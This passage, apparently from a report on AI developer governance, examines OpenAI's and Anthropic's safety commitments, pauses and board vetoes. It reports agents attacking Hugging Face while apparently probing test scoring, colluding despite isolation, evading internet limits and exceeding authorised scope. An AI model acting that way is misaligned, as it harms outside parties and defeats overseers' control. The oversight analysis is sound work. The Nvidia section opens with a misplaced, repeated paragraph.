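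- about 1 unit, if OpenAI planned to give 1% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

The sources' accounts rule out the first reading but include no figure that would settle the other two. OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could argue that work elsewhere in the company counted toward the commitment.

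On every reading, the promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. If the company later tripled its computing power, a fifth of the old amount would be less than 7% of the new total. To keep pace with the rest of the company, a safety team needs a share of future computing power, with a named recipient and a yearly minimum.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

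Sutskever's reasons are less clear. As a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He soon said he regretted the vote, but he never returned to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage grew worse after that dispute, and Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Company politics may explain part of the shortfall if the five are right, but if the other source is right, OpenAI's leaders never gave the work the priority they had announced.

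After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman defended a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This is a reasonable position about research, and it would have been a good reason to amend the promise publicly. But OpenAI had refused the team's requests without amending the promise, so "waived" is the fairest entry.

The objectors are also unusually hard to count in this case. OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While the provision was in force, outsiders could not tell from a former employee's silence whether he or she approved. Some former employees have since testified under oath. Rosie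 Campbell, who had worked on safety, said she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

Refusing chips to a safety team is overreach only if the chips went to expansion instead. Leike's complaint about products suggests they did, but only OpenAI's internal allocation records could confirm it.

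### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, from 2023, which implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

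Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table compares the old and new rules, following Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No such pledge |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may relax them | Anthropic starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
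| Protecting future models from theft by governments | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that can do AI research | A written case that Anthropic has controlled the risks, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A much higher threshold, and no promise of a written case |
| Reporting | A document on each model's tests and safeguards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals |

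The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still blame the company for letting people believe that the pledge was binding.

Anthropic (2026) said the new version drew on more than two years' experience. Its main argument was the familiar one about less careful rivals, but it also said that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, however, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the main problem was bad design and that he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

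Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach capability levels at which the old policy required protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

This also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they concluded that a model had crossed the line, the company would have to stop, so everyone had a reason to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. An overseer should take this admission seriously because it comes from inside the company. The same pressure applies to any developer whose own staff decide whether a burdensome rule takes effect.

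Finally, Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time unable to show that the risk from their models is either low or high. A company that pauses alone during that time, he argues, will mostly look as if it is raising a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping someone make a weapon was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

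Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of firm barriers to release. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that METR's original description of responsible scaling policies included a promise of delays where necessary, and that it would be odd to take this to mean delays only if rivals delayed too.

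The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on subjective judgements. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. In May 2025 it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stronger security standard had to withstand, the same month it put that standard into effect.

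However, Karnofsky's year of lobbying began well before Opus 4.6, and Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although the old rules didn't yet require one.

A developer may revise its safety commitments because it has learned something or because it wants looser ones. One test is whether its stated reason explains each change. Karnofsky's complaint about impossible targets explains why Anthropic stopped promising to keep governments from stealing its models. It is a weaker explanation for why the company stopped promising a written case on models that do AI research, since Anthropic had just published a similar report. Williams and Freund also name easy commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a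 certain capability. The rewrite therefore looks like learning on security and more like overreach on automated research, where Anthropic dropped an easy promise just as it was about to apply.

Anthropic later tightened some of the new rules. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who guard its mission, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July, was the ninth version in less than three years. When rules change this often, readers can reasonably use them to predict what a company will do this quarter, but much less reliably what it will do next year.

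Overseers also need to check which document the law covers. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so California may be able to enforce promises that no longer appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy, or may be unable to enforce some that remain in it.

### OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke out

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the following eight months, although its written policy was probably not the main reason.

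Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

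The next events concerned GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) covers the first restriction in the table. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cover the August pauses, and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September pause.

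| Announced | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped or restricted | Duration or restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Internal work on Astra without stronger controls | Work had to meet the controls |
| 18 August | The July attack | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | The July attack | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success | Restarted on 28 August |
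| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" | Access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities | Only a small group of testers |
| By 25 September | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |

News agencies disagreed about what triggered the last pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing those incidents.

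OpenAI began restricting Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the "Critical" rating that requires safeguards during development, so it acted earlier than its rule required. But the rule depends on what a model is capable of, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face before the company raised the possibility that Astra had reached the threshold. The controls it added in August didn't stop another agent from getting around its limits in September. An overseer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI followed its rules and that the rules were inadequate. The Axios headline suggests that OpenAI agreed, and anyone keeping a record should have saved the old text before the company rewrote it.

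It is uncertain how much the pauses set OpenAI back. The two-week pause was a third as long as the six-week delay that Amodei later called very substantial, and OpenAI started to release Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. The September pause was much broader, and OpenAI made its end depend on a condition instead of a date. A director should find out whether it interrupted anything that customers were paying for or only internal work.

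A pause after an incident is also weak evidence of whom the leader is trying to satisfy. After the July attack, OpenAI could expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if there was another, so a leader who cared only about shareholders might have paused too. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of concern for the public, because no incident prompted it.

Anthropic did pause other work after incidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Five months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic paused without the pledge, which supports Karnofsky's view that the old wording mattered less than people thought. The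 wording might have mattered more before the incidents, when nothing else was forcing the company to stop.

OpenAI's condition for restarting leaves the company to judge its own confidence. A better condition would name a test, a pass mark and someone outside the company to confirm the result. If OpenAI ran 300 independent trials in which an agent had a chance to break out, and none did, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But among 1,200 agents, a rate of 1% would still mean an average of 12 breakouts. To be equally confident that the average was below one, OpenAI would need about 3,600 trials without a failure. Both calculations assume that agents behave the same way in trials as in real work, which is doubtful if they can recognise a test.

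### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests. Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

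OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is better evidence of restraint than the pauses are. The company was trying to raise money from investors at the time, and it found the flaw in its own tests before the public had access to the model. But it had also just seen what such a flaw can lead to, so the earlier incidents contributed to the decision.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6 Astra's successor is harder to interpret because the company released Astra, which seems to have a similar tendency. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version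 has filters, so these figures don't measure what customers can do with it.

Either the newer model was worse or OpenAI had become stricter. If OpenAI had become stricter, its safety stakeholders would want to know whether GPT-6 Astra would pass the new standard. Running the same test on both models, with and without the filters, would answer this.

It is also unclear which written rule OpenAI applied, if any. The reported reason concerns how the model behaves, while the "High" and "Critical" levels concern what it can do. A decision that rests only on the leaders' judgement can be good, but it doesn't bind them when the next model has the same flaw and a rival has just released something better. Safety stakeholders should therefore ask OpenAI to turn the decision into a published standard.

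Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). That model may or may not be connected to GPT-6.1 Astra, but it shows how much a developer can gain from a model the public can't use. A safety committee should ask whether staff or agents still use GPT-6.1 Astra, under what restrictions, and whether OpenAI is using it to build its next model.

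### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't easily distinguish a developer that quietly delays a dangerous model from one that hasn't finished it, or a developer that quietly waives a rule from one that followed it. The public record therefore leaves out both restraint and overreach, and there's no obvious way to tell which it leaves out more often. Announced pauses are probably the least typical, because companies chose to announce them.

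Anthropic discloses more in its Risk Reports than most developers do, including about some models it uses only internally. But it sets its own goals, judges its progress toward them, and decides what to remove from the reports before publication. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had removed a significant part of the report. Many Anthropic employees can read the full text, so they are better placed than the public to notice if the published version is misleading.

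Even directors may not know enough. Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, testified that the directors were not confident that they were well informed, according to Courthouse News. Anyone with a right to internal documents should ask for the requests for computing power that safety teams made and managers refused. Those requests would have settled most of the argument about OpenAI's Superalignment team. They should also ask for a list of every exception to a safety rule, including those that leaders considered and rejected. Developers rarely publish either document.

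The scores below rate the public evidence that leaders of AI developers expand further than safety stakeholders would endorse. Strong evidence comes from published texts or named people and leaves little room for an innocent explanation. Moderate evidence leaves a serious alternative explanation, and weak evidence is little more than a suspicion or a promise.

| Case | What happened to the rule | Evidence of overreach | Evidence that leaders accepted a cost for safety | What could change the scores |
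|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment promise | Waived | Strong that safety staff objected, moderate that OpenAI broke its promise | Weak: the team got some computing power, but far less than 20% | Figures for all computing power spent on alignment since July 2023 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Rewritten first | Moderate on automated research, weak on security | Weak: more reporting, but no delay | Test results for Opus 4.6 and the internal drafts of the new rules |
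| OpenAI's pauses | Kept, but the rule was inadequate | Moderate: agents got past OpenAI's controls in July and again in September | Moderate: real delays, but after incidents | Warnings from staff before July, and the tests OpenAI used to decide on restarting |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No clear written rule | Weak | Moderate: OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but the details come from press reports | Internal use of the model, and its results beside GPT-6 Astra's on the same test |

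## Who inside the company can refuse: boards, trusts and founders' votes

A safety rule restrains a leader only if somebody can enforce it against the leader's wishes. Inside the company, that could be the board of directors (which appoints the chief executive), a committee of the board, or a separate trust that chooses some of the directors. Anyone relying on such a body needs to know whether it could stop an expansion the leader wanted.

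### What a working veto needs

A body has a working veto if it meets four conditions:

1. It has the legal power to stop the decision or to remove the people who made it.
2. It learns the relevant facts before the decision takes effect, and doesn't depend on the leader for all of them.
3. Its members don't owe their positions to the leader or profit from the expansion.
4. It can refuse and still be in place a few weeks later, with its refusal intact.

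Strength on one condition doesn't make up for weakness on another. A committee with full legal power can't stop a training run it hears about afterwards. The fourth condition depends on whether staff, investors and customers would side with the leader. It is the easiest to overlook because no charter mentions it.

An overseer should also check what happens if the body does nothing. A release that needs a committee's approval can't go ahead until the committee acts, but if the committee only has a right to intervene, the release goes ahead by default. That default favours the leader when the committee is busy or badly informed.

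### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board still controlled the whole business in 2023. The directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, and formally they could dismiss anyone. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he returned within five days.

Four OpenAI directors voted to dismiss Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the pressure that followed from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who owned valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

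The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. But OpenAI's new board, which had an interest in settling the matter, commissioned that review. The two accounts also overlap, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have reason to worry about safety too.

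The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's board tried and failed to stop an expansion, but much better evidence on the fourth condition. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and most of its members had no financial stake in the company, yet its decision lasted less than a week. The board was badly informed, as Tasha McCauley later testified, and it never gave the public a detailed explanation that might have won over the staff.

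If the board had dismissed Altman over a specific, documented danger, it might have kept more support. But the employees and investors would have had the same money at stake, and Microsoft could still have offered the staff jobs.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. In a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the corporation.

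Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is more useful than the one the board had in 2023, because a director worried about one model no longer has to choose between accepting it and dismissing the chief executive.

Three people or groups take part in a release decision, as Stokel-Walker describes it:

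1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The Safety and Security Committee can step in and stop the release.

The release therefore goes ahead unless the committee acts, so it matters a great deal when the committee sees the test results. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing its "Critical" rating. Two days would be far too little time for part-time directors to assess such a model, but the committee may well have had the results weeks earlier. A foundation director should be able to find out the exact date.

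The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee might have prevented that attack by demanding better procedures, but only if it had known the old ones were inadequate. A power over releases also doesn't stop the company from signing a contract for computing power that will later make a delay very expensive.

Independence is the weakest of the four conditions at OpenAI. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. If the foundation wanted to replace the commercial directors for taking too much risk, many of its directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she says of the directors who sit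 on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Even a director who sits only on the foundation's board has some reason to want growth. Each $100 billion added to OpenAI's value adds about $26 billion to the assets the foundation could spend on good causes. A director who wants to cure diseases with that money may find it hard to vote for a delay.

OpenAI has partly separated the roles. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the foundation but not of the commercial company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote. He can hear what the commercial directors hear, so his appointment helps the foundation's board stay informed as well as independent.

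People outside OpenAI can't be sure whether the committee would survive a serious refusal. Altman's supporters won in 2023 because staff and investors were almost united. Delaying one model for two months would probably provoke much less anger than dismissing him did. OpenAI could help settle the question by disclosing whether the committee ordered its 2026 pauses, approved them or only heard about them.

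### Five classes of shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they designed a different structure. It separates the right to profit from the company, the right to vote on general matters and the right to choose most of the directors. Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of the company's value |
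|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company formed by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
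| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, vote on how to use the Class F share. Each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute that percentage.

The founders have ordinary votes too. Financial Express found in a late version of the prospectus that each would hold about 1.6% of the total votes personally after the listing. For the seven founders, that adds up to about 11%, which brings their share of the general votes to roughly 61% if they agree. Zuckerberg has almost exactly the same percentage at Meta, but he needs nobody's agreement, and his votes decide every seat on the board.

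These powers were still in place when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

### Who can appoint and remove whom

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. The trustees don't run the company or set its strategy, so their power over a model release passes through several steps:

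1. The trustees elect four of the seven directors and can remove them.
2. The founders' 50.1% of the votes decides who fills the other three seats. Class A shareholders can vote on those seats but can't win without the founders.
3. The seven directors oversee the executives, and a majority of them could replace the chief executive.
4. The executives and their staff decide how to train and release Claude.

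The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. But they can elect four directors who are willing to dismiss him, and four votes out of seven are enough.

If the other three directors opposed a dismissal, all four would have to support it. Suppose each of the four has an 80% chance of supporting it and they decide independently. The chance that all four support it is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Real directors talk to each other, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The trustees could also replace a director who refused, but this would take time and warn the founders.

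After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and TIME reports that he said no. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Israel had a stronger case in 2023, when the trust elected only one of five directors. Now that it elects four of seven, directors chosen by people outside the company could legally dismiss the chief executive, much as OpenAI's board did.

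It is less clear who could stop a dangerous release without dismissing anyone. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus sending such decisions to the board. A board can normally give its chief executive instructions, so four directors could probably order a delay. But without a written rule that brings each such decision to the board, they would have to raise the matter themselves.

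### How founders and employees might overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the four directors the trust elects, so the founders can't use it alone to remove them. But they may be able to change the trust's powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it similarly allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It called this a failsafe in case the trust, which was an experiment, went wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

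If Mowshowitz is right about the new structure, an override would probably begin with at least four founders agreeing to cast the Class F votes for changing the trust's powers, after which the employees would approve the change with their Class E shares. If the trust lost its right to elect directors and nothing replaced it, the four seats it had filled would become ordinary ones, and the founders, with their 50.1%, would decide who filled them.

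Changing the structure would still be difficult because, according to Stokel-Walker, it needs substantial agreement from several parties. A trustee should ask Anthropic's lawyers which changes the founders and employees can make together, what majority of each group they would need, and how much notice the trustees would get. With enough notice, the trustees could use their powers before losing them.

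The employees' votes could also protect the trust, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and some might refuse to help remove a safeguard. But staff depend on the founders for their jobs, and many would lose money if the company slowed down, so they also have reasons to support an override. They would probably side with the founders if the trustees had tried to dismiss Amodei over a quarrel, but might not if the trustees had produced evidence that a model was dangerous.

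An override would also embarrass the founders, because Anthropic described the trust on the front page of the prospectus for its shares and could hardly abolish it in secret. The trust can therefore deter the founders even if it can't finally stop them.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' special votes can expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. The founders' and employees' special shares lapse when the transition ends, about a year and a half after the number of founders falls below three.

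Until then, each departure concentrates power in the founders who stay. With three left, any two could direct 50.1% of the votes while together owning about 3% of the company. If the remaining founders can't reach a majority, which could easily happen when their number is even, their special votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

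The trust becomes stronger once the special shares lapse, because it keeps its four seats while the founders and employees lose the votes that Mowshowitz thinks could overrule it. Public shareholders gain only limited control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. A bidder who bought most of the Class A shares could replace only some of the other three directors in any one year, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

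This would make Anthropic very hard to take over even without its founders, which may help if a bidder wanted to misuse its models. But its later managers would also escape the restraint that Marris expected takeovers to provide.

### How independent and informed Anthropic's overseers are

The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so in that respect they are more independent than anyone else with power over it. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the choice of five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have since been able to choose their successors, so the founders' direct influence should fade, though they may well choose people like themselves.

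The directors the trustees elect can own shares, so they may be less disinterested than the trustees. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares through stock units, according to Financial Express. At the listing price of $83 they were worth about $780,000, which is unlikely to influence a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. He wouldn't profit personally from those shares, but he might care how much the fund has to give away.

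In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI safety researcher, so they need good advice from people who don't answer to the executives they oversee. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

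Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to let only independent directors nominate board members. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of its board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board is supposed to limit the founders, but here it allowed one of them to help look for directors. The trustees still decide whom to elect to their four seats. They should find their own candidates if the committee suggests people the founders would be comfortable with.

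The trustees seem to be better informed than OpenAI's board was in its early years. They used to receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and since April 2026 they have been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report. Such a review matters most when the trustees suspect that the company's own report is wrong, but they must know enough to suspect it, and they have other jobs.

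### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Nobody inside the other large developers has a comparable veto. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes, so he can choose every director. An independent director can vote against a training run or resign in protest, but Zuckerberg can replace a board that refuses him.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Those shareholders could not have won a vote without Zuckerberg, so he had the power to ignore their warning, though following their advice might not have avoided the payment.

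Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's management and board make the final decision. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Demis Hassabis can argue for delaying a model, but if Alphabet's leaders disagree, he has no separate board or trust to support him.

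Musk's position at xAI is the strongest of all, because he holds 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Any SpaceX director who wanted to slow down the company's AI work would have to persuade him.

The table applies the four conditions to these structures. The entries are judgements based on the public record, and internal company documents could change several of them.

| Who might refuse | Legal power | Timely information | Independence from the leader | Surviving a refusal |
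|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong | Failed within five days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Strong over releases, less clear over training | Unknown | Moderate: its chair is not on the commercial board | Untested |
| Anthropic's trust | Strong over directors, indirect over models | Moderate | Strong financially, but founders helped choose the first trustees | Untested, and perhaps open to an override |
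| Meta's independent directors | Weak against Zuckerberg | Unknown | Weak, since he can replace them | Unlikely |
| DeepMind's leaders | None against Alphabet | Strong | Weak, since they work for Alphabet | Unlikely |
| SpaceX's independent directors | Weak against Musk | Unknown | Weak, since he can replace them | Unlikely |

Most developers' published rules don't fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, as well as governance, including who is responsible for decisions. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Only three developers had a board-level risk committee.

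A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so many could have improved a lot by copying each other. But these scores measure what a company has written down. A company can raise its score by creating a committee with no power to refuse anything, while a board that asks hard questions may get no credit if it has no formal committee. The scores are therefore more useful for finding missing safeguards than for judging whether existing ones work.

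### What Nvidia's reversal shows about depending on one person

OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and OpenAI announced a deal for his return within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not sustain the decision against opposition from staff and investors.

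The board unanimously accepted Huang's resignation. On 17 November its chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later they reinstated him, again unanimously. According to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO after 11 days. What changed?*, employees, investors, business partners and customers had called for his return. Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) reports that an open letter asking for it collected more than 100,000 signatures.

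The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour after talking to him, and that senior government officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. Those may be the reasons it changed its mind. It also kept the investigation going under independent directors and set up a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls. This is more than OpenAI's board achieved in 2023. The chairman who had refused to reinstate Huang also kept his position.

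Still, the directors abandoned a public decision within a week. Huang had no voting majority to threaten them with, since every Nvidia share carries one vote. But investors and staff believed the company was worth much less without him, and that belief may be more powerful than a majority.

Nvidia's shares rose by between 25% and 33% before the market opened on the day of Huang's return, so the earlier price was 20% to 25% below the new one. Taken at face value, this means investors thought Huang was worth a fifth to a quarter of the company. But early trading is a rough guide, and some of the rise was probably relief that the government had no objection and that the uncertainty was over.

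Almost any board would be reluctant to dismiss its leader if doing so would greatly reduce the company's value. Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion and would lose 20% of that, or $200 billion, by dismissing its leader, while delaying one model for three months would cost $5 billion. A board that can only dismiss the leader will tolerate a dangerous release unless it expects the harm to exceed $200 billion, whereas a committee that can delay the release can act as soon as the expected harm exceeds $5 billion.

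For this reason, OpenAI's power to halt a single release is more useful to safety stakeholders than the much broader power its board had in 2023. Anthropic could add a similar power by requiring board approval for its most capable models, as Williams and Freund suggest. The trustees then wouldn't have to threaten Amodei's job over a disagreement about one model.

Most Nvidia shareholders seem to have wanted Huang back, so a board that serves shareholders was right to reverse its decision. The danger is to people whose interests the share price doesn't reflect. A leader whom investors consider irreplaceable can count on their support against a safety committee, even when the committee is right.

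### The case for founder control and mission trusts

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes let the company delay or abandon a profitable product without fear that shareholders will replace the directors. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may do this even when their shares would lose value. The founders' votes also protect the company from a hostile takeover.

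Dividing power among Anthropic's seven founders is safer than giving it to one, because a single founder who becomes reckless can't control the vote. How much safer depends on whether the founders ever disagree. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. They have similar views on AI and similar fortunes tied to Anthropic, so they could easily all make the same mistake.

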